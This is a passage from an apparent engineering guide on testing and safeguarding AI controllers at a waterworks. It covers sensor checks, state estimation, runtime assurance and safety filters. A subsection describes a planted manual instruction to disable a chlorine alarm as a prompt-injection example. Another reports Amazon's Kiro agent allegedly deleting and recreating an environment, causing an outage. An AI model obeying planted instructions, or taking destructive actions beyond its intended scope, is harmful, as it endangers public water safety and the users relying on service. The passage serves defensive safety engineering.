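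Before training, the supplier should set aside some records for testing. NSA says the training and test sets must not overlap, which takes care with sensor data. If a program picks test rows at random, the row for 10:05 may end up in the test set while those for 10:00 and 10:10 are in the training data. The model can then score well by memorising the neighbouring rows. Holding out whole weeks, or the most recent few months, gives a more realistic score.

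The operator also has to decide what counts as a failure. The records show what the staff did, which was not always best, but not how much chlorine would have remained after a different dose. One workable rule is to flag any case where the model's dose differs from the staff's by more than 0.5 milligrams per litre and let an engineer judge it.

If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* when *n* is large. To claim that the model fails less than once in 10,000 doses, the operator needs about 30,000 trials with no failures. If there is one failure, the number rises to about 47,000.

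The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, but five-minute readings are not. It takes only 104 days to collect 30,000 of them. If the water typically stays much the same for six hours, those 104 days contain about 420 different situations, and the bound is roughly 1 in 140 rather than 1 in 10,000. Collecting 30,000 different situations would take more than 20 years.

The trials also have to be representative of service, which is very hard to achieve when emergencies are rare. A model can complete a long test on records from a calm summer without an error, but that result doesn't show how it would perform in a storm. Even if the test includes storms in the right proportion, a high average accuracy can hide failures during them. A model that got every storm dose in the two-year record wrong would still be right 99.9% of the time. Ten bad doses in a row during a storm are also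 worse than ten scattered over a year, because they affect 50 minutes of water without a break.

Testing storms separately helps, but there are few of them. If the model handles all three storms on record, and had not trained on them, an exact calculation gives an upper bound of 63% on its failure rate in storms. (The 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.) Lowering that bound to 5% would take about 60 tests without a failure, as with the pollution detector, and at the recorded rate 60 storms would take 40 years. Simulated storms can provide enough tests, but the result is then only as reliable as the simulator. Using storm tests to look for failures is more realistic than using them to prove that there won't be any, and the operator would learn something important from even one failure in three storms.

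The operator can gather more evidence by running the model alongside the staff for a few months and sending its doses to a log instead of the pump. This tests the model on live readings, so it can also expose a unit or sensor that differs from those in the training data.

### Installing the tested model and retraining it

Someone can still install the wrong file after the tests. To check for this, the operator compares the hash of the model that passed with the hash of the installed one. The operator should also check the settings and the unit-conversion program this way, since a change in either can alter a dose. If the supplier compressed the model to fit a small controller, the operator has to test the compressed version, because its doses may differ slightly from the original's.

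A second check is to feed the installed system a fixed set of past readings and see whether it gives the same doses as in the acceptance test. This is especially useful when the model runs on the supplier's computers and the operator has no file to hash. If the operator sends the same 100 readings every night and the doses change one night, the supplier has probably updated something.

NSA calls for verification and validation every time new data or user feedback goes into a model. Retraining can introduce new faults. If a probe has been reading low for months, retraining on its readings teaches the model to treat the fault as normal. Once the model controls the pump, the new records contain its doses instead of the staff's. A supplier who uses those doses as labels without checking the residual chlorine may train the next version to repeat the previous one's mistakes.

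Before retraining, the staff should find out why accuracy fell. As a rule of thumb, NSA suggests that gradual changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt and dramatic ones are more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable place to start, but many abrupt changes in infrastructure have innocent causes, such as a new sensor or a switch to another river as the water source. An attacker could also make changes gradually. The maintenance log is probably a better guide than the speed of the change.

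Frequent retraining can help a model keep up with drift, but it leaves the operator less new data for judging each version. If the supplier delivers a new version every month, the operator has only a month of fresh readings to judge it by, or about 120 different situations on the assumption above. The operator can partly make up for this by running the old and new versions on the same records and examining every case where they disagree. It should also keep the old version ready to reinstall.

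### When the supplier will not show its data

Suppliers often have good reasons to keep training data private, since it may belong to other customers. The operator can still ask for several things in the contract, although each provides less assurance than it appears to.

- **A component list.** CISA suggests asking for a software bill of materials, which lists the parts of a program, and for details of where the supplier hosts its models. If a public model turns out to be compromised, the list shows whether the product contains it. But the minimum contents are the same for AI as for any other software, so a list could be complete without saying anything about training data. The operator should ask for the name and date of each dataset as well.
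- **Test reports.** A claim of 99.9% accuracy means little unless the report also gives the number of trials in each condition, how the supplier chose them and what it counted as a failure. The supplier can add the coldest water and the number of storms in its training data without handing over a single record.
- **A certificate.** NSA advises customers to consider requiring formal certification that a model is free from *known* compromised data. A supplier who never looked could sign that honestly. The operator should ask which checks the supplier made.
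- **Notice of known faults.** The contract should cover faults found at other customers' plants, set a deadline for reporting them, and require notice before any change to the model.
- **The right to disable AI features.** Besides this right, CISA suggests asking whether the product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud. During acceptance, the operator should try both by switching the AI off and unplugging the network cable, to see whether the pump carries on under its fallback.

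The contract should also limit what the supplier can do with the plant's records. CISA points out that operators may not want suppliers to train models on operational data, which can be sensitive. The supplier needs those records for the dosing model but not for its other products.

The operator can get its best evidence without the supplier's data by keeping back some of its own records and testing each new version of the model on them. It can tell the supplier only whether the model passed, so that nobody can tune the model to the test. However, the most valuable test cases are also the most valuable training cases. If only three storms are on record, the model can't learn from any storm the operator keeps back. The supplier could train three trial versions, leaving a different storm out of each, test each version on the storm it wasn't trained on, and then train the final model on all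 three storms. But the operator would have to trust the supplier to run that test fairly, and the final model couldn't be tested on an unseen storm until another one occurred.

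## Checking live inputs

Even a well-tested model will set a wrong dose if a sensor gives it wrong readings. *Interpretable Event Diagnosis in Water Distribution Networks* (2025) simulates four kinds of sensor fault: heavy noise, a reading of zero after a power failure, an offset proportional to the true value, and a drift that grows until it reaches a limit. A few lines of code can catch a pH of zero, but detecting a slow drift may require several sensors and some statistics. It makes sense to run the simple checks first and use the more demanding ones for faults they miss.

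### Range, rate and freshness

A range check rejects values that are impossible or very unlikely, such as a pH of 0 in river water. The limits have to be wide enough for the worst real conditions, including how cloudy the water gets in a severe storm.

A rate check rejects changes that are too fast to be real. Suppose the river's pH can change by at most 0.1 between readings. A fall of 0.5 between consecutive readings must then be a fault, but the same fall over five readings could be real. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, states this as a formula. If a quantity can change by at most ρ per reading, a change of *a* over *m* readings can be real only if |*a*| ≤ *m*ρ.

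Slower faults get past these checks. Klymenko proves that no test on a single sensor's readings can distinguish a slow drift in the sensor from an equally slow change in the water, because both produce the same readings. In simulations with one sensor, Klymenko's program noticed 207 drifts but attributed only two to the sensor and classed most of the others as real changes. When it also had a second sensor that measured how fast the quantity was changing, it identified the right cause for 198 of 213.

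A reading can also be in range but an hour old. The sensor itself should attach the time of measurement, because a faulty gateway may re-send an old value with a new timestamp. If the sensor can't do this, a program can look for repetition. Klymenko treats six identical readings in a row as a sign of a stuck sensor, and four in a row that each exactly match an earlier reading as a sign of re-sent data. At the waterworks, collecting six readings would take nearly half an hour. A pH meter that rounds to one decimal place may also correctly show 7.2 all afternoon, so Klymenko's program switches off the repetition checks for sensors with such coarse resolution.

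### Voting among sensors

If two pH probes disagree, the staff know that something is wrong but not which probe to believe. With three probes, the plant can use the median. For example, readings of 7.2, 7.3 and 5.9 give 7.2. As long as two probes are right, the median can't fall outside the range of their readings.

If each of the three probes is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, at least two will be wrong together about 0.03% of the time, or for roughly 30 readings a year. But probes in the same plant are rarely independent. If the staff calibrate all three with the same expired solution, the probes will give the same wrong value, and it will pass the vote. A shared fault that is present 0.1% of the time affects about 100 readings a year, more than three times as many as the independent faults. A probe from another maker, on its own sampling pipe, might help with shared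 faults, but a fourth identical probe would not.

### Physical laws and the residual test

Sensors that measure different quantities can check one another if a physical law connects those quantities. *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations* (Eshkofti, Sandberg and colleagues, 2025) uses the relation between a pump's flow and its head (the pressure it produces, expressed as a height of water). The method distinguishes faults in the pump from faults in the rest of the system. Conflicting readings may therefore indicate a worn pump rather than a faulty meter.

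State estimation applies the same idea to many measurements at once, and grid operators depend on it. The *state* is a small set of unknowns from which every measurement should follow. A program looks for the state that fits all the readings best, by making this total as small as possible:

*J* = Σ ((*z*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ(*x*)) / σᵢ)²

Here *z*ᵢ is a reading, *h*ᵢ(*x*) is what that reading should be if the state is *x*, and σᵢ is the meter's standard deviation, the typical size of its random error. The residual is the difference between *z*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ(*x*). Dividing it by σᵢ gives more precise meters more weight.

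Some residuals remain even when every meter is healthy. If the errors are only normally distributed random noise, *J* follows a chi-squared distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, where *m* is the number of measurements and *n* the number of unknowns. The operator looks up the value that *J* would exceed only, say, 5% of the time from noise alone, and treats a larger *J* as a sign of bad data.

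Suppose one of the smaller pipes at the waterworks splits into two. The inflow meter reads 100 cubic metres an hour and the outflow meters read 60 and 52, each with a standard deviation of 2, so 12 cubic metres an hour more seems to leave than enters. The best fit moves each reading by 4, to an inflow of 104 and outflows of 56 and 48. Each residual is two standard deviations, which contributes 2² = 4 to *J*, so *J* is 4 + 4 + 4 = 12.

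The imbalance gives the same answer more quickly. It is 12, and its variance is also 12, because the variances of the three meters (4 each) add up. The test value is therefore 12²/12 = 12. With three measurements and two unknowns, since the inflow is the sum of the outflows, there is one degree of freedom, for which the 95% threshold is 3.84. Noise alone would produce an imbalance this large about once in 1,900 sets of readings, so at least one meter is probably wrong.

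A 95% threshold is too low for a test that runs every five minutes, because it would reject about 5,000 good sets of readings a year. Raising the threshold to 15.1 would cut this to about ten, but then the imbalance in the example would pass. The operator can address this by waiting for one more set of readings and testing the average of the two. If the average imbalance is still 12, its variance falls to 6 and the test value rises to 24. This assumes that the noise in the two sets is independent.

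With only three meters, the test doesn't show which one is wrong, because all three residuals are the same size. If the plant adds a second inflow meter that reads 111, the best-fitting inflow becomes 106.8, and *J* is 19.4 against a threshold of 5.99 for two degrees of freedom. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes the usual next step, which is to divide each residual by its own expected spread, remove the measurement with the largest result and fit the rest again. Here the original inflow meter scores 4.4 and the others 2.7, 2.1 and 2.1. Without it, the readings differ by only 1, and *J* drops to 0.08.

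In the three-meter example, readings of 112, 60 and 52 give an imbalance of zero, so they pass at any threshold. But the true inflow may be 100, with all three meters reading 12% high because somebody entered the same wrong calibration factor for each. A pump that doses chlorine according to the metered flow would then add 12% too much. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) gives the general rule that an error that fits the model's equations leaves the residuals unchanged. Because no threshold can catch such an error, the operator needs a measurement that doesn't share it, such as the rate at which a downstream tank fills.

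In an intermediate case, some errors agree with one another but conflict with the other meters. Removing the measurement with the largest residual may then discard a good one. *SOCP Convex Relaxation-Based Simultaneous State Estimation and Bad Data Identification* (2018) found that, in such a case on a three-node grid, the standard procedure identified none of the bad measurements, while a method that estimated the state and the errors together did identify them.

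A large residual can also come from a real event. If the inflow had been 12 higher than the outflows, the cause might have been a leak. In one test case in *Centralized Dynamic State Estimation Algorithm* (2025), leaving out the measurements with the largest residuals did not restore the fit, because the grid had a short circuit and the protection equipment needed to act. Discarding the readings as faulty would have hidden the short circuit. Similarly, a fall in a water utility's chlorine readings may mean contamination or just an offset in the sensor. *Online Detection of Water Contamination Under Concept Drift* (Li, Malialis and colleagues, 2025) uses two thresholds to distinguish them.

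### Inputs unlike the training data

Readings can be accurate but unlike anything in the training data, such as those from the model's first storm during a cold spell. A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores how far each set of readings is from the training data. The score might be the distance to the most similar training rows, or how much several models disagree. The operator rejects any set that scores above a threshold.

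Engineers usually choose the threshold from ordinary data, since they can't collect unexpected inputs in advance. Wen and Chen (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Pay Off for Industrial Monitoring?*, set it at the 95th percentile of the scores on the training data, so 5% of those data would count as abnormal. At the same rate in service, the waterworks would get 5,000 false alarms a year. The 99.9th percentile would give about 100, but more of the abnormal inputs would go undetected.

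False alarms tend to be more frequent in service than the threshold implies. In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), detectors with thresholds set on training data raised 1.94 times as many false alarms as intended, because normal data had changed since training. Recent records that the model did not train on are a better basis for the threshold. Even then, the usual statistical guarantee assumes independent samples, which successive sensor readings are not. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of sensor data from a space launcher, acknowledges this problem. Its detector wrongly flagged 9 of 60 runs of a known type.

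Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, sets the threshold according to how many misses the operator will accept. The AI controls a simulated local electricity grid. Zhang collected situations in which it did much worse than a reference controller, then set the threshold so that only 10% of them would score below it and stay with the AI. A conventional optimisation program, the fallback, took over in 75.8% of the day-long test runs, which removed 94% of the AI's excess violations of grid limits in the critical situations. Accepting 20% misses lowered the use of the fallback to 61.5% and the share of excess violations removed to 88%. Many of the test days seem to have been unusual by design, so a real grid would probably need the fallback less often.

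The table compares recent error rates, including those of Klymenko's program, which checks for sensor faults and sudden changes rather than unfamiliar inputs. Zhang's detector comparison and *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a test suite for AI controllers, both set the threshold at the level that catches 95% of the abnormal inputs. This makes detectors easy to compare, but an operator can't set a threshold that way without already having the abnormal inputs.

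| Study | Data | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klymenko | Simulated signals with added faults and changes | 3.7% | 0.22 an hour |
| Klymenko | Recorded industrial signals with added faults and changes | 19.2% | 3.6 an hour |
| Klymenko | A water-circulation rig | 1 of 33 experiments | 46 an hour |
| Wen and Chen | 12 electricity meters with added faults; two forecasting methods | 64% and 70% | About 93% of all alarms |
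| Zhang | A simulated grid; several detectors | 5%, by choice of threshold | 5.8% to 8.4% of familiar cases |
| *OOD-RL-Bench* | Control tasks; the best detector | 5%, by choice of threshold | 37.8% of normal inputs |

Klymenko's program missed five times as many events on recorded signals as on simulated ones, which is a good reason to discount results from simulation alone. It raised 3.6 false alarms an hour on signals with one reading a second, or one false alarm per 1,000 readings. If the waterworks had the same rate per reading on each of its model's seven inputs, it would get about 700 false alarms a year, or two a day. The staff could handle that if most alarms took a minute to dismiss, but not if each one switched the plant to its fallback for an hour.

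Wen and Chen's models were especially poor at detecting stuck meters, which a simple check for repeated readings can often find. Simple checks are therefore still needed alongside a sophisticated detector.

The score may also be a poor measure of danger. In Zhang's experiments, four standard detectors were good at recognising unfamiliar days, but their scores had almost no relation to how badly the AI broke the grid's limits on those days. The rank correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. Zhang's own score, based on disagreement among several networks that predict the results of an action, reached 0.46. An operator who wants to rank alarms by urgency should first test the score against past errors in the model's output.

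### Separating instructions from data in text

None of these checks works on the manual pages that the waterworks' language model assistant reads. The assistant receives the question and the retrieved page as one stream of text, and it may treat a sentence in the page as an instruction. For example, a page for contractors might include the line "disable the low-chlorine alarm before continuing". An assistant that only answers questions might repeat this line at the wrong moment. If it also had access to the alarm settings, it might disable the alarm.

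The operator can reduce the risk by limiting what the assistant reads. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) grades AI agents by whether they use no outside data, data from predefined sources, or data from anywhere. Access to more sources makes an agent more useful but also easier to mislead. An assistant for pump repairs can probably work from approved manuals without searching the web.

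Developers can also put the retrieved page between markers and tell the model to treat everything inside them as reference material. This helps, but nothing guarantees that the model will interpret the markers correctly. Where the task allows, it is safer to have an ordinary program extract only the facts the model needs into fields with fixed formats. For example, a field that accepts only a pressure between 0 and 20 bar can't contain a sentence. However, this also removes the warnings and explanations around the number.

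Another option is a filter that looks for instructions in retrieved text, but it would raise many false alarms because repair manuals consist largely of instructions. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, there are models for which a separate prompt filter cannot tell harmful prompts from innocent ones if it runs much faster than the model.

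### What to do with a rejected input

The chlorine pump needs a setting every five minutes, so the model can't decline to answer when a reading fails its checks, as an assistant can when a page fails. The simplest response is to hold the last good value, which works for short gaps in quantities that change slowly. But the water may change during the gap, for example if the storm that knocked out the sensor also brought in dirty water. The plant can use the rate limit to decide how long to hold a value. If the pH can change by up to 0.1 per reading and the model can tolerate an error of 0.3, the plant can hold the value for three readings, or 15 minutes.

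The plant can also replace a rejected reading with an estimate from other sensors. If it has rejected the inflow reading of 100, it can add the two outflows and use 112. But the three values will then always balance, so the residual test can't detect a later failure in an outflow meter. The estimate also makes the data look complete, so staff may leave the broken meter unrepaired for months. The program should label the value as an estimate wherever it appears and give the staff a deadline for the repair.

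Holding and estimating both keep the AI in control with weaker information. Switching to the fallback removes the AI from control, which is better when several readings fail together or the inputs are unfamiliar, because there is no single bad value to replace. But a fixed dose may work poorly in the unusual conditions that triggered the switch. The fallback may also need one of the rejected readings, since even a fixed dose per litre depends on the flow meter. For each sensor, the operator should check that the fallback can run without it or provide a second source for the reading.

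Whichever response the plant chooses, someone still has to find the cause of the problem. Klymenko points out that staff who misidentify it can send a technician to a working sensor or ignore a real change in the water.

### Correct inputs and wrong outputs

A model can set the wrong dose even when its readings are perfect. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues identify three sources of error in the learning process in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), which add to any errors in the inputs. The type of model may be unable to represent the right relation, the training data are only a sample of the possible conditions, and the training program may not find the best version of the model.

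Error rates can be high even on familiar inputs. *EvEMTBench* (2026) tests models that detect faults in power grids, such as short circuits. On two of the grids, the models missed about 19% to 26% of the time windows that contained a fault, even though the data were of the kind they had trained on. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would have been unlikely to reject these data. On unfamiliar types of grid, the models instead reported a fault in nearly every window, including those before the fault began and after it ended. An input check might have caught these false alarms, but only a check on the output could have caught the misses on familiar grids.

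## Automatic checks on outputs and actions

A check on the chlorine dose works the same way whether the error came from bad training data, a faulty sensor or the model itself. The table lists eight kinds of automatic check, roughly from the simplest to those with the strongest guarantees. The exceptions to this order are a reviewing model, which provides no guarantee, and gradual rollout, which limits the harm from an error instead of preventing it.

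| Check | What it guarantees | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and limit check | The value stays in a fixed range | Every command passes through the check | A value in range is wrong for today's conditions |
| Restricted permissions | The AI cannot make certain changes | The access settings are right | Someone grants too much access |
| Simulation of the action | The action breaks no limit in the simulation | An accurate simulator and starting state | The harm comes after the simulated period |
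| Second model as reviewer | Nothing certain | The two models make different mistakes | Both make the same mistake |
| Runtime assurance | The plant stays within its limits, whatever the AI requests | A working fallback and an accurate model of the plant | The fallback takes over too late |
| Safety filter | The same, with smaller corrections | Accurate sensors and an accurate model of the plant | A sensor reads low |
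| Protection system | The plant goes to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit | Its own working sensor and valve or switch | A hidden fault, or no state that is safe |
| Gradual rollout with reversal | An error affects few people at first | The fault appears during the trial | The fault is rare or slow |

### Format and limit checks

The program that receives a dose can first confirm that it is a single number, in milligrams per litre, and that the model produced it within the last five minutes. The time matters because if the model crashes, its last dose may stay in memory and the controller will keep reading it. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that attaches a unit to every value and tests each consequential action against hard limits before running it. The units prevent a figure in kilograms an hour from being mistaken for one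 in milligrams per litre.

The program can then apply the plant's rule that the dose must be between 1 and 4 milligrams. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes clamping, which moves an out-of-range value to the nearest limit. For a dose *d*, the result is min(4, max(1, *d*)). This is reasonable for a dose of 4.1. But if a misplaced decimal point turns 2.0 into 20, clamping gives 4, which is twice the right dose. Rejecting a value that far out and using the fallback is safer, since something is probably broken.

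A carelessly written limit check can also accept something that isn't a number. Dividing zero by zero in a program usually gives a special value called "not a number", and testing whether this value is greater or less than anything returns "false". A check that rejects doses below 1 or above 4 will therefore let it through, while a check that accepts only doses from 1 to 4 will stop it.

If the check sits on the only route to the pump, no dose outside the range can get through. The operator should look for other routes, such as a maintenance laptop that writes directly to the controller.

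### Restricted permissions

Permissions limit what kinds of action an AI can take. In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) survey AI agents that help run networks and cloud services, and divide the agents' tools into those that read, those that propose and those that execute. The waterworks' assistant could be allowed to read the alarm settings and draft a change, but have no account that can apply it. The dosing model could be allowed to write to the dose target in the controller but not to the ceiling on the pump setting.

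Limiting the permissions of the assistant's account is a strong safeguard against planted instructions, because no text in a manual can give the assistant a permission its account lacks. However, several permitted actions may combine to achieve something forbidden. If the assistant can edit a script that runs every night under an engineer's account, it can use the engineer's permissions through that script.

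A disruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in December 2025 centred on access rights. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes. According to The Standard's account of the report, Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use was interrupted for 13 hours.

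Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access rights) and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual action. The disruption was limited to Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that they made mistakes more common. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that the agent had deleted the environment. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

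The two accounts differ on who was to blame, but both support narrowing access rights, which would have stopped the change whether a person or an agent had requested it. Amazon is right that the fault in the role had nothing to do with AI. But an agent can use excessive rights faster than a person and perhaps in less predictable ways, so a mistake in its permissions is more dangerous.

### Simulating the action first

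A simulation can take into account the current state of the plant, unlike a fixed limit. Suppose another AI at the waterworks controls the flow into a small storage tank with an area of 10 square metres. The water must not rise above 5.0 metres, and the district that the tank supplies draws 0.02 cubic metres a second. The level is 4.80 metres, and the AI requests an inflow of 0.09 cubic metres a second. The request passes a limit check because the inlet valve can deliver that flow. But the tank would gain 0.07 cubic metres a second, so the level would rise by 7 millimetres a second and reach 5.0 metres in under half a minute.

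A check that simulates the next 20 seconds would predict a final level of 4.94 metres, so it would also allow the request. But if the level sensor is accurate only to 5 centimetres, and the district might stop drawing water, the true level after 20 seconds could be anywhere from 4.89 to 5.03 metres. Engineers call this range the reachable set. A cautious check rejects the request if any level in the set is over the limit.

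The simulation must also cover the steps between the current configuration and the new one. Bilal and colleagues note that after finding a good new configuration for a network, engineers still have to deploy it without a temporary disruption. At the waterworks, an AI might propose moving a district from one water main to another. The pressure may be normal before and after the move, but if the valve to the old main closes before the valve to the new main opens, the district has no water in the meantime.

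Some harm develops too slowly to simulate with any confidence. For instance, a simulation of the next hour won't show damage to a filter from months of overdosing.

### A second model as reviewer

Simulators can't easily test a written repair procedure, so an operator may ask a second language model to review it. The second model might detect steps that are missing or out of order. But it is as hard to verify as the model that wrote the procedure, and Grosvenor and colleagues warn that it often shares the first model's training lineage and blind spots. They have an interest in this argument because their own product relies on fixed rules and validated physics, but the argument applies to any pair of similar models.

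A reviewer model is more useful if the operator shows it only the proposed procedure and the approved rules, because a web page that misled the first model may also mislead the reviewer. The reviewer should be able to reject a procedure but not rewrite it, because the new version would be unchecked. Engineers can test the reviewer by planting known errors in good procedures and counting how many it misses.

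### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a trusted monitor checks only whether a simpler controller could still keep the plant safe after the AI's action, not whether the action is right. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known design, Simplex, in a 2001 article. Simplex has an untrusted controller, a verified fallback and a rule for switching between them.

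Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of sorting a list. A fast but unverified program sorts the list, and a small verified program checks the result. If the result is wrong or late, a slow but verified program does the sorting. A controller's command is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. The Simplex architecture therefore rejects any command that might make the plant unstable and accepts the rest, even though they may be incorrect.

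At the storage tank, the fallback could be a simple controller that closes the inlet when the tank is nearly full and opens it when the tank is low. Every ten seconds, the system would go through these steps:

1. The AI requests an inflow.
2. The monitor calculates how high the water could rise if the request went ahead for ten seconds and the fallback then took over.
3. If the result is no higher than 5.0 metres, the request goes to the valve.
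4. Otherwise, the fallback takes control and closes the inlet.
5. The AI gets control back only when the level has fallen well below the switching point, say to 4.3 metres. Without this gap, control could pass back and forth every few seconds.

Suppose the inlet valve takes 30 seconds to close. To be cautious, the engineers assume that water keeps entering at the full rate until the valve has closed. With ten seconds until the next check, the level could rise for 40 seconds at 7 millimetres a second, or 28 centimetres in total. The fallback must therefore take over above 4.72 metres. If the district might stop drawing water, the level could rise by 9 millimetres a second, which lowers the switching point to 4.64 metres.

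The monitor has to switch to the fallback before the plant reaches the limit, while the plant is still in its recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can keep it safe. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 article, compares switching at the limit to stopping a car just before it hits a wall.

*Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) defines such a region by two conditions. The region contains no unsafe state, and from any state in it, the fallback's next action keeps the plant inside. If the plant starts in the region and the monitor allows only AI actions that keep it there, the plant can never reach an unsafe state. This is true however the AI works, so the operator can retrain the AI without verifying the monitor again, provided the plant and its limits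 stay the same.

For the tank, the boundary of the region is a single water level. For a plant with many interacting quantities, engineers using Sha's method take the largest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere in the space of those quantities) they can find that fits inside the limits and that the plant never leaves while the fallback controls it. Foo notes that chemical processes typically have no precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to find the region by experiment. This probably applies to chlorine dosing.

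A common shortcut is to simulate the AI's own control for a short time and switch to a fallback if the simulation breaks a limit. Miller and colleagues show that the switch can come too late. In the tank, a 20-second simulation passes the AI's request when the water is at 4.80 metres. Ten seconds later the water is at 4.87 metres and a new simulation ends at 5.01, which is over the limit, so the fallback takes over. But the valve needs 30 seconds to close, and by then the water could be at 5.08 metres. A longer simulation would solve the problem here, but Miller and colleagues point out that any length engineers choose can be too short for another plant.

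The shortcut led to some violations in their experiments, which simulated vehicles and aircraft following a leader. They also trained a switching rule by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for unsafe states. This rule was safe in every scenario tested and often increased use of the untrusted controller by more than 50%, though the older method used that controller more in two scenarios. However, their proof of safety applies to the best possible rule under that penalty, which training may not find.

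According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the untrusted software cannot corrupt the trusted part, that the trusted part runs on time, and that the fallback works despite the faults the design allows for. If the AI and the tank's fallback share a computer and the AI uses up all the memory, the fallback may fail when the plant needs it.

Taking a majority vote among three advanced controllers built by three teams is often no safer than relying on one simple fallback. Foo gives Sha's model of why. If a program has complexity *C* and a team spends effort *E* on it, its reliability over a fixed period is e^(−*C*/*E*), in suitable units. Suppose one team with the whole budget can reach 90.5%. With a third of the budget, each of three teams reaches 74.1%, and the chance that at least two of their programs work is 83.3%, even if they fail independently. A fallback one-tenth as complex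 reaches 95.1% with a fifth of the budget. Sha chose this formula because it fits some plausible assumptions about software, so the numbers only illustrate the advantage of simplicity.

Aircraft provide the best examples of the design in use. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one derived from the older 747, whose control laws had been in use for over 25 years when Sha wrote. The normal controller should keep the aircraft in a state from which the secondary one could take over. Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which the untrusted controller was a person, an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn in May 2016. The jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds before an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up.

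Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from its model. If the tank's valve has aged and now takes 60 seconds to close, switching at 4.72 metres could let the water reach 5.21 metres. The safeguard therefore depends on regularly timing the valve.

### Monitors drafted by language models

Writing monitors is slow because engineers have to turn manuals and regulations into exact rules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes having general-purpose models, such as language models, draft the monitors. The model cannot approve its own drafts; a separate tool, such as a proof checker, tests each one and returns any errors for the model to correct.

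The tool can prove that a program implements a rule, but not that the rule is what the operator meant. Suppose the tank's manual requires the level to stay below 5.0 metres "except during a supervised test". A model might draft a rule that allows a higher level whenever the plant is in test mode, even if no supervisor is present. A program that implements this rule perfectly could still violate the manual's limit, so an engineer has to check the rule against the manual.

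Zheng and colleagues note that some properties can't be monitored live, such as those that depend on hidden physical states or slow calculations. At the waterworks, laboratory tests for germs may take a day, so a live monitor has to use chlorine and contact time as substitutes. Engineers often set thresholds for such substitutes by testing, which provides useful evidence but not proof. The paper sets out a research agenda rather than a finished method, so for now an operator should treat drafting as a way to save engineers' time.

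### A safety filter on the storage tank

Simplex takes control away from the AI completely. A safety filter instead changes the requested action as little as possible. For the storage tank, it could use this rule:

inflow ≤ outflow + 0.01 × area × (limit − level)

At 4.8 metres, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.01 × 10 × 0.2 = 0.04 cubic metres a second, so the filter cuts the requested inflow from 0.09 to 0.04. If the AI had requested 0.03, the filter would not have changed it. At 5.0 metres, the highest permitted inflow equals the outflow of 0.02, so the level can't rise further.

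The rule works because the level rises at a rate of (inflow − outflow) ÷ area. Each second, the water can therefore rise by at most 1% of the remaining gap. At 4.8 metres the gap is 20 centimetres, so the level can rise by 2 millimetres a second. After 100 seconds at the highest permitted inflow, the gap is about 7 centimetres and the level rises more slowly. It approaches 5.0 metres but never passes it. Engineers call a quantity used this way, here the gap, a control barrier function.

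The filter relies on the level sensor. If the sensor reads 0.3 metres low, it shows 4.7 when the tank is already at its limit, and the filter still permits an inflow of 0.05. The water can keep rising until the sensor shows 5.0, when the true level is 5.3. An operator who knows that the sensor could be this far out can set the filter's limit at 4.7 metres, though this reduces the tank's usable storage. The level can also reach 5.1 if the outflow meter shows 0.02 but the district is drawing only 0.01.

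With the factor of 0.01 in this rule, the filter must also run at least every 100 seconds, and more often if the valve responds slowly. If the filter ran only every five minutes, like the dosing model, the permitted inflow of 0.04 would raise the level by 60 centimetres before the next calculation.

Rules can also conflict. Suppose the inlet pipe needs a flow of at least 0.03 cubic metres a second to stop dirt settling in it. When the water level is above 4.9 metres, no inflow satisfies both this rule and the one that prevents overflow. The engineers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and overflow is presumably the greater danger.

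The choice between a filter and Simplex affects performance. The filter starts to reduce the AI's flow of 0.09 as soon as the level passes 4.3 metres, whereas the Simplex monitor allows the full flow until the level reaches 4.72 metres and then stops it. Zheng and colleagues suggest combining the two, using a filter to correct individual actions and a switch to the fallback for serious failures.

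### Protection systems

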